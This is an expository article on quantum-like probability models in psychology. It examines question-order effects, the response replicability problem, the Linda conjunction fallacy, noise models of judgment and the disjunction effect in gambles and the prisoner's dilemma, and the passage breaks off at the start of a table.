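Suppose a pollster asks someone whether Clinton is honest, then whether Gore is, and then whether Clinton is again. Most people would presumably give the same answer about Clinton both times. Khrennikov and colleagues showed in 2014 that a model based on projection cannot produce both this repeated answer and an order effect between the two questions. Jerome Busemeyer, a coauthor, had helped to develop the projection model of question order.

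Researchers expect people to repeat their answer when a question is asked twice in a row (A-A) and when another question comes in between (A-B-A). They call this the response replicability effect. Projection guarantees repetition in A-A, but not always in A-B-A.

In the mayor example, a respondent who has just called the mayor honest says yes to competence with probability 0.75 and no with probability 0.25. If she is then asked about honesty again, she says yes with probability 0.75 after a yes on competence and 0.25 after a no. Her chance of repeating her first answer is therefore 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 0.625, so more than a third of the people who called the mayor honest would change their answer. With lines 45 degrees apart, half would. The mixture of firm and undecided respondents that fitted the Clinton–Gore poll predicts fewer reversals, since only the undecided quarter can change, but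 about 9% of the whole sample would still reverse their answer about Clinton.

### Why projection cannot give both effects

No choice of angles or dimensions avoids the conflict. As in the proof of the QQ equality, A and B are the projectors onto the two yes answers, and the probability of yes to A and then yes to B is the squared length of BAψ. When the interviewer asks A again, Pythagoras' theorem splits this into two parts:

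‖BAψ‖² = ‖ABAψ‖² + ‖(1 − A)BAψ‖²

The first part is the probability of answering yes, yes, yes, and the second is the probability of answering yes, yes, no. If nobody ever takes back a yes to A, the second part is zero for every ψ, so BA = ABA.

Taking the conjugate transpose of both sides reverses the order of each product and leaves each projector unchanged, so BA = ABA becomes AB = ABA. Since AB and BA both equal ABA, the projectors commute, and the order of the questions cannot affect the answers.

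This version of the proof, which Tull and Ozawa also give, assumes that people repeat their answers whatever state they start in. A psychologist might object that real people occupy only some of the possible states. Khrennikov and colleagues therefore required repetition only in a small neighbourhood around a state that does occur. A single state is enough if people repeat their noes as well as their yeses. If everyone who says yes to A and then yes to B says yes to A again, BAψ = ABAψ. If everyone who says no to A and then yes to B says no to A again, AB(1 − A)ψ = 0, so ABψ = ABAψ. Together these give ABψ = BAψ, so people in that state show no order effect.

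Noisy questions don't help either. Quantum theory can describe a noisy yes by an operator M. Unlike with a projector, applying M twice need not have the same effect as applying it once. The probability of a yes is the inner product of ψ with Mψ, and under the standard rule for changing the state, the probability of two yeses in a row is the inner product of ψ with M²ψ. If every yes is to repeat, M² must equal M, which makes M a projector. Khrennikov and colleagues proved a more general version of this result.

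### How often people really repeat an answer

The conflict only matters if people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Khrennikov and colleagues thought this "almost certain" for many poll questions, but they had no systematic study to cite. They also allowed for exceptions. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after a question about losing weight. And in a 1962 experiment, observers asked which of two patches of light contained a faint extra signal did not reliably give the same answer to the same display.

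People can recognise a repeated poll question, unlike a barely visible signal, so memory is the obvious explanation when they repeat their answers. Khrennikov and colleagues anticipated this explanation. They replied that if memory and a wish to be consistent can explain these answers, someone needs to say why such ordinary factors don't also explain the results credited to quantum-like models, and why psychology needs those models at all.

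Busemeyer and Wang (2017) ran the most direct test, reported in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* They recruited 325 people online and gave them 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects before, such as approval of Barack Obama and satisfaction with the country. Participants answered A, then B, then A again, each time on a slider from 0 to 100. They also had to memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two questions, to make their first answer harder to recall. The final question reminded them that they had just thought about B and asked what they thought about A "AT THIS MOMENT".

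Many answers changed, and the standard deviation of each participant's changes across the 12 issues averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 points for a quarter of participants and above 15 for another quarter. Busemeyer and Wang had predicted from an earlier quantum-like model that the two answers to A would be less closely related in pairs where the answers to A and B were less closely related. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between these two measures was 0.86.

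That correlation is weaker support than it looks. Some questions get less stable answers than others, and unstable answers correlate poorly with any other measure, including later answers to the same question. A classical model with noisy answers would therefore predict much the same pattern. Participants also recalled nearly all the numbers, so the memory task may not have stopped them from remembering their ratings. The wording of the final question encouraged them to think again.

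People can also move a slider without changing their answer from yes to no. Busemeyer and Wang's model predicts that only 10% of people would cross the midpoint of the scale, and so reverse their answer, even for the least compatible questions they simulated.

The experiment had no condition in which A came twice in a row. Busemeyer and Wang rejected that control because it would have shortened the delay and made recall easier. They could have kept the delay the same by putting an unrelated question between the two A's. If B disturbs the answer to A in the way the projection model requires, more people should change their answer to A after B than after the unrelated question. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change in answers came from B.

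The evidence on A-A repetition is no better. In *A double-slit experiment with human subjects*, Duffy and Loch-Temzelides asked 1,620 people how far they agreed with the statement "I like the color green", on a scale from 0 to 10. In one group, 808 people entered a number and saw it displayed. Those who had chosen a number from 2 to 3 or from 7 to 8 then answered the same question again, usually within seconds. They report that second answers could differ from first ones, but the standard deviation they give for this group's second answers, 1.49, does not measure how many people changed their answer. It would have been about the same if everyone had repeated their number exactly and about a tenth had chosen from the lower range.

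The other 812 people didn't reveal their first number and said only whether it was one of 2, 2.5, 3, 7, 7.5 or 8. Their second answers were more spread out, in a pattern that reminded Duffy and Loch-Temzelides of interference. However, 57% of this group said their number was on the list, while 29% of the first group had recorded a number that was on it. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, many of the 57% had probably picked a number that wasn't on the list, perhaps because they read the list as a range from 2 to 8. Their scattered second answers would then be weak evidence about people changing their minds.

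*Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence for A-A repetition "very scant" and the 2017 A-B-A results controversial. It is still reasonable to expect exact repetition for many yes-no questions, but there is much less evidence for it than for the order effects.

### Quantum instruments

The proof depends on projection determining both the probability of an answer and the respondent's state afterwards. Quantum instruments separate these, so two instruments can give the same probabilities for a question but change the state differently.

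Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, used this freedom to combine order effects with exact repetition. Their model has four basic states, one for each pair of opinions on A and B, and the two questions are compatible. Asking A reveals the opinion on A and then sets the opinion on B to the opposite answer. Asking B does the same with A and B swapped. Someone who says yes to A will then say no to B and, when asked again, yes to A. The order effect arises because the first question determines both answers. The probability of yes to A and no to B is the initial probability of yes to A if A comes first, but the initial probability of no to B if B comes first.

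This proves that the combination is possible, but the model cannot fit the Clinton–Gore poll. Everyone in the model gives different answers to the two questions, while only about 22% of the poll's respondents did. The model also satisfies the QQ equality trivially, because the share giving different answers is 100% in either order.

The same two authors published a more realistic model in 2021. It divides people into three types:

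| Type | Effect of an answer on the opinion about the other question | Answers to the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Different only if the two opinions already differed |
| 1 | Makes it the opposite | Always different |
| 2 | Makes it the same | Always the same |

The last column does not depend on which question comes first, so the QQ equality holds for any proportions of the types and opinions. Respondents also give the same answer when a question is repeated after the other one. According to Tull and Ozawa, the model matches the Clinton–Gore data with an error of 0.75%, but it uses 11 adjustable proportions to fit a table with six independent numbers.

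The model doesn't require quantum theory. Busemeyer and colleagues explain that each person in it can start with a definite opinion on both questions, and that answering replaces one definite state with another. Tull and Ozawa, one of whom helped devise the model, restate it as a deterministic classical model. Types 0 and 2 alone make up the previous section's minimal repeat-choice model, and type 1 adds people who give the opposite of their first answer.

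The QQ equality holds here because the rules for the types treat the two questions symmetrically. Other instruments need not have this symmetry. Suppose everyone remembers their answers. People asked about Clinton first give the same answer about Gore, while people asked about Gore first judge Clinton on his merits. Every repeated question gets the same answer, and there is an order effect. Nobody answers the two questions differently when Clinton comes first, but some people do when Gore comes first, so the equality fails.

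Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) recognise this freedom in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*. They argue that models of cognition should use measurements that are repeatable but not projective, and note that such measurements can satisfy or violate the equality. They consider this useful because some data on how readers respond to literature violate the equality. But the equality was the projection model's best prediction, and a class of models that can fit either result no longer predicts it.

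In the projection model, an order effect shows that the questions are incompatible. But in Ozawa and Khrennikov's instrument models, the questions are compatible and the order effect comes entirely from how answering changes the state. An order effect alone therefore cannot show that people are unable to hold definite opinions on both questions at once.

### Adding a memory for past answers

In 2023, Busemeyer proposed another repair, which keeps the incompatible projectors and adds a record of past answers. When A is asked again, some people form a new judgement from their current beliefs, and others copy their earlier answer. The first two answers come from the original projection model, so the QQ equality still follows without any adjustment. But the share of people who copy is a free parameter, so if projection alone would make half of respondents change their answer to A, the model can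 fit any rate of change from zero to a half.

Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues developed a third model in 2025, in which everyone uses memory. Besides a belief state, each person has a memory for each question with three possible settings: "yes", "no" and "not yet asked". The model works as follows:

1. If the memory for a question is set to "not yet asked", the person answers by projecting the belief state, as in the original model, and the answer goes into memory.
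2. If the memory already holds an answer, the person repeats it and the belief state stays as it is.

A-A and A-B-A repetition follow from the second rule. Order effects and the QQ equality follow from the first, because neither question has a stored answer when it is first asked. However, the 2025 model uses a two-dimensional belief space with one line for each answer, so it also implies the Grand Reciprocity equations, which most of the polls violate.

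The memory is classical. It stores a definite label and copies it on request, and a classical model could use the same memory. Adding the memory removes the contradiction but gives no new reason to prefer projection for the first two answers.

The model has the unusual consequence that someone may repeat that Clinton is honest because she remembers saying so, even though the question about Gore has since changed what she believes. A pollster could test for this by rewording the second question about Clinton so that people treat it as new. Without a remembered answer to repeat, some people should reverse themselves at the rate projection predicts, while people with settled opinions should answer as they did before.

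### A classical record of the conversation

Tull and Ozawa asked in 2026 which of these results depend on quantum theory. They used process theories, a mathematical framework that describes systems by how processes fit together. They drew each question as a box that takes in a mental state and outputs an answer and a new mental state. The state can be classical or quantum, so the same diagram can represent either kind of model.

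A quantum model that specifies only the probabilities of the answers, and uses a standard rule for how the state changes, cannot produce both order effects and exact repetition of answers. If the modeller can freely choose how the state changes, both quantum and classical models can produce the two together.

The classical model that fits almost any sequence of answers is simple to build. The mental state is a record of the questions and answers so far, and the model looks up the probability of the next answer given that record. The only requirement is that later questions do not affect earlier answers. For the Clinton–Gore poll, three states are enough: "nothing asked yet", "last answer yes" and "last answer no". After a yes to Clinton, the model gives a yes to Gore with probability 0.92, the rate found in the poll. Tull and Ozawa also show how to extend such models so that people always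 give the same answer when asked the same question again.

A record like this doesn't explain why people answer as they do. It satisfies the QQ equality only when the data it copies satisfy it, and it would fit the Rose–Jackson poll just as exactly, even though the equality fails there.

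## The Linda problem

The projection model of question order describes people who answer two questions aloud. In 2011 Busemeyer, Pothos, Franco and Trueblood applied the same projections to people who make a single judgement, assuming that they silently answer two questions to reach it. Their main example was the Linda problem, which produces probably the best-known error studied in the psychology of probability.

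Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the problem in the early 1980s. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. More than 85% judged her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more probable than the second. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

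*Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, by Costello, Watts and Fisher, gives rates for the conjunction fallacy from below 10% to above 85% across different examples, with the highest rates when one part of the conjunction is likely and the other unlikely. The fallacy persists in experiments that control for how people read "and" and "probability", so misreading alone doesn't explain it. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda resembles a feminist instead of how probable the statement is. Critics replied that nobody had said exactly how to measure the resemblance.

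### Feminist first, bank teller second

In the 2011 account, reading the description sets the direction of the belief state. To judge "bank teller", a person projects the state onto the "bank teller" line. To judge the conjunction, she first projects the state onto "feminist", the more likely part, and then projects the result onto "bank teller". The squared length of the final vector is her probability for the conjunction.

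Suppose the state lies at 0 degrees, "feminist" at 30 and "bank teller" at 80:

| Judgement | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | cos² 30° | 0.75 |
| Bank teller | cos² 80° | 0.03 |
| Feminist, then bank teller | cos² 30° × cos² 50° | 0.31 |
| Bank teller, then feminist | cos² 80° × cos² 50° | 0.01 |

In the model, "feminist bank teller" is ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone because of interference. The route to "bank teller" through "feminist" has an amplitude of 0.56, and the route through "not feminist" has one of −0.38. If the person judging never considers whether Linda is a feminist, the two amplitudes largely cancel and leave 0.17, which squares to a probability of 0.03. If the person has already decided that Linda is a feminist, only the first route remains, and 0.56 squared gives a probability of 0.31.

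Both the angles and the order in which the two parts are evaluated can be chosen freely. If "bank teller" comes first, the model no longer predicts the fallacy. In *Quantum probability theory as a common framework for reasoning and similarity*, Trueblood, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) say it is reasonable to assume that people start with the likelier part, and they accept that this is a psychological assumption added to the mathematics. They also cite two earlier experiments that fit the model, in which the fallacy was weaker when people judged the unlikely event before the conjunction instead of after it.

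In the sequential account, a conjunction can never be more probable than the part that comes first, because the second projection can only shorten the vector. In the example, the conjunction cannot exceed 0.75, wherever the "bank teller" line is placed. Hampton (2013), in *Quantum probability and conceptual combination in conjunctions*, objects that this leaves out the guppy effect, in which something is a better example of a combined category than of either part. A guppy, for instance, is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. For probability judgements, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Quantum Models of Conjunction Fallacy on the World Wide Web*, cite several experiments in which participants rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts, a form of the fallacy that the sequential account cannot explain.

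### The order effect the account needs

The account also requires an order effect. "Bank teller, then feminist" can't be more probable than "bank teller" alone, so if "feminist, then bank teller" is, the two orders must give different results. It also follows that more people should say yes to "bank teller" when the question about feminism comes first, since those who do include everyone who says yes to both. In the example, the share who say yes rises from 0.03 to 0.46.

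Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested whether such order effects occur. French students read a short description of a person and answered two yes-no questions about them, in one order or the other. The experiments used four descriptions that had produced conjunction fallacies in earlier studies:

- Linda, with questions about feminism and bank telling.
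- Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative. Is he an accountant, and does he play jazz as a hobby?
- Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Is he over 55, and has he had a heart attack?
- K., a Russian woman. Does she live in New York, and is she an interpreter?

The seven tests came from three experiments. In one, 496 unpaid students answered questions on paper about Mr F. and Bill. In another, 302 paid students answered on computers about all four people. In the third, 354 unpaid students answered on computers about Linda alone.

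Only two of the seven tests, Mr F. on paper and Linda with unpaid students, showed a significant order effect. A non-significant result is poor evidence that there is no effect, so Boyer-Kassem and colleagues also checked whether the data could exclude an effect larger than 10 percentage points. They could for K. and for Mr F. with paid students, but the other three tests were inconclusive. The data from all seven violated the Grand Reciprocity equations, so models with one line per answer fail here as they did for opinion polls.

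The unpaid Linda experiment, which did show an order effect, violated the QQ equality. When the bank teller question came first, 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions, compared with 35% when the feminism question came first. The account also predicts that more people will call Linda a bank teller when that question comes second, but the share was 7.8% when it came first and 7.0% when it came second. The order effect appeared instead on the feminism question, where the share who called her a feminist rose from 33% when that question came first to 56% when it came second. Among the paid students, the bank teller share did rise, from 1.3% to 4.1%, but those percentages represent two and six people.

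A defender could object that yes-no answers are a poor guide to probability judgements. A student who thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a bank teller will presumably answer no, as will one who thinks the chance is 3%. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that supporters of the account describe the conjunction as two yes-no questions and use the same model for order effects. This is a fair reply to the published account, but a revised one could treat answers and estimates differently.

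The two negligible order effects are weaker evidence than they appear. A margin of 10 points allows a small order effect, and therefore a small fallacy, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues justified the margin partly by citing how much their own results varied. Their students also never judged the conjunctions, so nobody knows how many would have committed the fallacy. A better test would measure both the order effect and the fallacy in the same group of people.

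### Probability or confirmation

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. Linda's description confirms that she is a feminist but not that she owns an umbrella, although she very probably does. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, argue that the fallacy depends on whether the evidence confirms the added part of the conjunction, not on how probable that part is. If they are right, few people will rank "bank teller who owns an umbrella" above "bank teller".

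Several other theories instead imply that the fallacy becomes more common as the added part becomes more probable. Tentori and colleagues ran four studies that varied probability and confirmation separately, and the results consistently favoured confirmation. Tentori and Crupi (2013) raised this objection directly against the quantum-like account in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, arguing that existing findings either contradict the account or give it only limited support.

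Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*, replied that their model is consistent with the main results of the four studies. The earlier example shows how this could be true if "owns an umbrella" is placed at 13 degrees, which gives it a probability of 0.95. "Owns an umbrella, then bank teller" has a probability of 0.14, less than half the 0.31 for "feminist, then bank teller", even though owning an umbrella is more probable than being a feminist. If owning an umbrella and being a bank teller are compatible questions, the model predicts no fallacy.

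So the quantum-like account doesn't imply that more probable additions produce more fallacies, and the objection doesn't refute it. But researchers can use the confirmation account to predict which addition will mislead people, because they need to know only what the description supports. The quantum-like account can match the same results only after someone chooses the angle or declares the questions compatible. In their reply, Busemeyer and colleagues also pointed to the QQ equality as a precise prediction with no free parameters, but that prediction failed among the unpaid students who judged Linda.

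### Miscounted memories

Costello and Watts explain the fallacy with the model they also applied to question order, in which people count memories and sometimes miscount. Each remembered or imagined case has a chance d of being misread. A true A is counted with probability 1 − d, and anything else is wrongly counted as A with probability d, so the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

This pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale. The model also assumes a slightly higher error rate for conjunctions, which give people more to misread. Suppose the error rate is 0.20 for single events and 0.25 for conjunctions, and the true probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller". The average estimates are then 0.23 and 0.27, so the conjunction is rated more likely. Individual estimates vary around the averages, so some people will commit the fallacy even when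 the average for the conjunction is lower.

Costello and colleagues compared this model with the quantum-like one by asking 83 students in Dublin about Irish weather. According to the 2011 account, events should be compatible when people often experience them together and judge them from the same background knowledge, and compatible events should rarely produce the fallacy. Cold and cloudy days in Ireland seem to meet these conditions. Yet the fallacy rate ranged from 37% to 66% across twelve pairs of weather events. Only one pair, "sunny and sleety", showed any statistical sign of incompatibility, and it had the lowest rate. They concede that their test of incompatibility is indirect.

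They also used pairs in which one event causes the other. On the quantum-like account, people consider the cause first, so they can judge the conjunction more probable than the effect but not more probable than the cause. The students judged it more probable than the cause about as often as they judged it more probable than the effect.

More troublesome for the quantum-like account is what happens when people's estimates are added and subtracted. Classical probability requires the following combination, the addition law, to equal zero:

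P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

It also requires the two expansion identities to equal zero:

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

P(A and B) + P(not A and B) − P(B)

The simplest version of the noise model uses one error rate throughout, so miscounting adds the same amount, d, to every estimate. The addition law adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the errors cancel. Each expansion identity adds two estimates and subtracts one, so an error of d remains.

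In the quantum-like model, suppose people consider A before B. By Pythagoras' theorem, "A, then B" and "A, then not B" add up exactly to A, so the expansion identity for A is zero. The identity for B is not, because of the interference term. Write δ_B for the probability of B judged alone minus its total probability after A. The expansion identity for B is then −δ_B, and the addition law comes to +δ_B. The table compares both models with the average results that Costello and Watts report:

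| Combination | Noise model | Quantum-like, A first | Quantum-like, B first | Observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition law | 0 | δ_B | δ_A | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| Expansion of A | d | 0 | −δ_A | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Expansion of B | d | −δ_B | 0 | 0.20 to 0.43 |

In the quantum-like model, one expansion identity is zero and the other is equal in size to the addition law, whichever event comes first and whatever the angles. For the angles in the Linda example, with "feminist" first, the addition law gives −0.43 and the expansion identities give 0 and 0.43. In the data, however, both expansion values are large and the addition law is close to zero.

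Costello and colleagues found the same problem with a combination of estimates that includes no single event, so interference cannot affect it. They added the estimates for "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A and B", then subtracted the estimate for "A or B". In the quantum-like model with a fixed order, the result must be zero. Across nine pairs of weather events, the averages for 66 students ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, roughly twice the usual size of an expansion identity, as the noise model predicts.

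All of this assumes that people keep to one order for each pair of events. If they instead always start with the more likely part, the order can change from one conjunction to the next. In the Linda example, "not a bank teller" has a probability of 0.97 and would come before "feminist". The two expansion identities then become 0.13 and 0.43, both positive, as in the data. The addition law becomes −0.13 if "A or B" is worked out as one minus the probability of neither. A quantum-like model with changing orders therefore avoids part of the criticism. But it does not explain why the addition law averaged close to zero for one pair after another in the data of Costello and Watts, where 15 of 16 pairs were within 0.08 of zero. The model could include miscounting too, but miscounting would then explain the result without interference.

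Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, argue that recent experiments also contradict the noise model's explanation of the conjunction fallacy. By Tentori and colleagues' analysis, random error is one of the explanations that predict a more common fallacy as the added part becomes more probable. Costello and colleagues answer that some reasonable error rates reproduce the link with confirmation. This reply is no better than the quantum-like one, since in both cases the model can accommodate the finding but didn't predict it.

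The order effect in Yearsley and Trueblood's 2017 study of the US primaries is also evidence against the basic noise model, because random errors in counting memories give no reason for order to matter. Costello and Watts respond by adding priming, which has the problems with the Clinton–Gore poll described earlier. They also point out that Yearsley and Trueblood applied the quantum-like model to numerical estimates, so its supporters can't dismiss the addition law by saying the model covers only yes-no answers.

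### The conjunction as a new concept

Aerts and colleagues in the Brussels group propose that people judge a conjunction in one step, not two. They treat "feminist bank teller" as a new concept with its own meaning, and people judge how well it fits Linda. Its state is a superposition of the states of the two original concepts, and interference between them can make the conjunction seem more probable than one or both of its parts. This covers the cases that the sequential account rules out. But ruling them out was that account's clearest restriction, and without it fewer results could count against the Brussels model.

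Aerts and colleagues looked for support in counts of web pages, measuring how strongly two terms belong together by how often they appear on the same pages. To represent the one-step judgement, they calculated what share of the pages containing a combined term, such as "pet fish", also mention a third term, such as "guppy". They compared this with the share for pages containing only one of the original terms. They report that combining terms typically produces increases at least ten times as large as any that order effects could produce.

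This doesn't tell us much about how people judge conjunctions. "Guppy" can easily be more common on pages about pet fish than on pages about pets, which is consistent with classical probability because adding a condition can raise a conditional probability. The comparison also favours the one-step account by design. In the sequential version, a page containing "pet" has to contain both "guppy" and "fish" to count, whereas in the one-step version a page about pet fish has to contain only "guppy".

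### Betting on Linda

The usual argument that the conjunction fallacy is irrational involves bets. Suppose a bettor sets her prices by the probabilities in the example, 0.31 for "feminist bank teller" and 0.03 for "bank teller". She pays 31 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and she sells a ticket worth a dollar if Linda is a bank teller for 3 cents. She has spent 28 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two tickets cancel out, and if Linda is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor owes another dollar. She therefore loses at least 28 cents in every case.

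Pothos and colleagues argued in 2017 that quantum probability can still be rational by this standard. For a fixed sequence of questions, its probabilities obey the classical rules, so no set of bets on that sequence alone can guarantee a loss. Guaranteeing a loss requires combining bets from different contexts, and those bets may not be about the same event.

Bets on the mayor survey show when the argument works. With the numbers used earlier, a fair price is 56 cents for "yes to competence, then yes to honesty" and 25 cents for "yes to honesty", asked alone. A bookmaker can't exploit this apparent conjunction fallacy, because no single respondent can settle both bets. The first bet pays only if the interviewer asks about competence first, the second pays only if the interviewer asks about honesty first, and whichever question comes first changes the respondent's state.

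Pothos and colleagues show that following quantum rules does not in itself expose people to a sure loss. They do this by rewriting quantum probability as a set of classical probability spaces, one for each context. A classical model in which context matters can be defended in the same way, so this defence gives no reason to prefer the quantum model.

It also doesn't justify the usual answer to the Linda problem. Thinking about whether Linda is a feminist may change what a participant believes, but it doesn't change Linda's job. Linda's employer could settle both tickets on the same day, and the participant would lose the 28 cents. She would lose money in the same way if her prices came from miscounted memories. Costello and colleagues call human judgement "surprisingly rational" because they think the underlying process follows classical probability, but the noise in that process still produces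 prices that a bookmaker could exploit.

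## Gambles, the prisoner's dilemma and judgements that unfold over time

According to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, someone who would choose an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should choose it when they don't know. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) that people often break this rule. They asked 98 participants to imagine having just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then offered them the same gamble again. 69% accepted when they knew they had won the first time, and 59% when they knew they had lost. When they didn't know the first result, only 36% accepted. Acceptance averaged 64% across the two known results, so not knowing lowered it by 28 percentage points.

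Shafir and Tversky found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. According to Pothos and Busemeyer's 2022 review, players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. The average of the two known rates is 9.5%, so not knowing raised cooperation by 27.5 points. Psychologists call both results the disjunction effect.

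Tversky and Shafir explained the gambling finding by people's reasons for playing again. Winners can afford another bet and losers want to make up the loss, but someone who doesn't know the outcome has neither reason. They also found that people followed the principle once they were aware of what they would choose after each outcome.

Their formal version uses prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.65 and a loss of x dollars is worth −x^0.75. A winner compares keeping $200, worth 31.3, with an even chance of ending on $400 or $100, worth 34.5. A loser compares staying $100 down, worth −31.6, with an even chance of ending $100 up or $200 down, worth −16.6, so both should play. Someone who ignores the unknown first result compares 0 with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, worth −0.2, and should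 refuse. This account uses ordinary probabilities, and only the reference point changes.

### How well the gambling result replicates

*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) lists how often participants in several experiments gave each combination of the three answers. Adding up these frequencies gives the acceptance rates below. The last column is the unknown rate minus the average of the two known rates.

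| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992 | 98 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 2001 | 35 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 55 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, mixed order | 94 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
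| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.09 |

Among the later experiments, only Lambdin and Burdsal's, with 55 participants, has an unknown rate below both known rates. Kühberger and colleagues found no significant effect in any version of their experiment, including one with real money. In the last row, not knowing the outcome made people more willing to gamble.

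Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated the 1992 work with 890 people online. They did not reproduce the gambling result, but they reproduced a related one, in which people pay to postpone a decision until they learn an outcome that wouldn't change it. The prisoner's dilemma effect has replicated better, in several later studies.

Broekaert and colleagues traced the order effect they found to the 429 participants who had turned down at least one of ten one-off gambles. When the unknown results came first, these participants accepted gambles more often without knowing the result than after a known win or loss. When the known results came first, they accepted slightly less often without knowing the result, but this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for ties). Prospect theory as Tversky and Shafir used it cannot explain the increase.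 It also implies that people should gamble more as the stakes rise, but these participants gambled less.

### Does the effect violate classical probability?

*The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2025) shows that much of the quantum cognition literature is mistaken in treating the effect as a violation of that law. The law connects probabilities within one situation, and telling people the result of the first gamble creates a different situation. The fact that the first gamble was either won or lost therefore does not imply, as that literature argues, that the rate of accepting a second gamble when the result is unknown must lie between the rates after a known win and a known loss.

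In their example, half of a population would gamble again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. The acceptance rate is 50% after a known win, 50% after a known loss, and zero when the result is unknown. Nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because nobody would accept after both a known win and a known loss.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive the limits the principle places on group rates. If everybody obeys it, the unknown rate must be at least the sum of the two known rates minus one, and at most their sum. For the 1992 gamble, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28. The observed rate of 0.36 is above this, so the group rates are compatible with everybody obeying the principle.

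Thirty of the 98 participants gave individual answers that broke the principle. Twenty-six accepted after both known results but refused when they didn't know the result, and four did the opposite. But choices can vary from one day to the next, and Tversky and Shafir left a week or more between the questions. If every participant had answered each of the three questions independently and at random, with the group's rates as probabilities, the expected number of violations would also have been 30. The count therefore can't show that these people had a stable preference that broke the principle.

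The prisoner's dilemma is a stronger case. Cooperation when players don't know the opponent's move should be at most 3% + 16% = 19%, but it was 37%. Random slips don't explain this if they are equally common in all three conditions, since cooperation was only 3% in one of them.

However, the principle only applies if a player's choice has no bearing on the event. Someone who expects her opponent to reason as she does may treat her own choice as evidence about the opponent's. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 20 and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector gets 25 and a lone cooperator 5. If she thinks the opponent will match her choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 5 + 15q to her and defecting 25 − 15q, so she should cooperate if q is above two-thirds. Once she knows the opponent's move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and defecting earns her 5 more. Her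 reasoning uses classical probabilities, though game theorists may object to it on other grounds.

### A quantum-like model of the prisoner's dilemma

*A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) uses a state vector with four amplitudes, one for each combination of a belief about the opponent's move and an intended action. A player who doesn't know the opponent's move starts with an amplitude of 0.5 on each combination. A player who knows that the opponent defected starts with 0.707 on each of the two combinations that include that belief and zero on the other two.

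The player then deliberates, and the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, the rule for how quantum states develop over time:

ψ(t) = e⁻ⁱᴴᵗ ψ(0)

The matrix H, called the Hamiltonian, is the sum of two parts in this model. The first part represents the payoffs. It shifts amplitude between the two actions, and a number μ, which grows with the gain from defecting, sets how strongly it favours defection. With this part alone, a player who knows the opponent's move defects with probability ½ + μ/(1 + μ²) at the moment of choice. A player who doesn't know the move defects at the average of the rates for the two known moves, because the payoffs change her intended action but not her belief. The part of her state in which the opponent defects therefore doesn't interfere with the part in which the opponent cooperates.

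The second part represents cognitive dissonance, the tendency to bring beliefs into line with actions. Someone leaning towards cooperation comes to think the opponent will cooperate too. The number γ sets the strength of this link. Because beliefs can now change, both halves of the state can reach the same combination of belief and action, and their amplitudes add before squaring, like the two routes to one answer in the opening section.

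*A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* uses μ = 0.51, γ = 2.09 and a decision time of π/2. These settings give the following probabilities:

| Belief and action at the moment of choice | Knows opponent defected | Knows opponent cooperated | Average of the two | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
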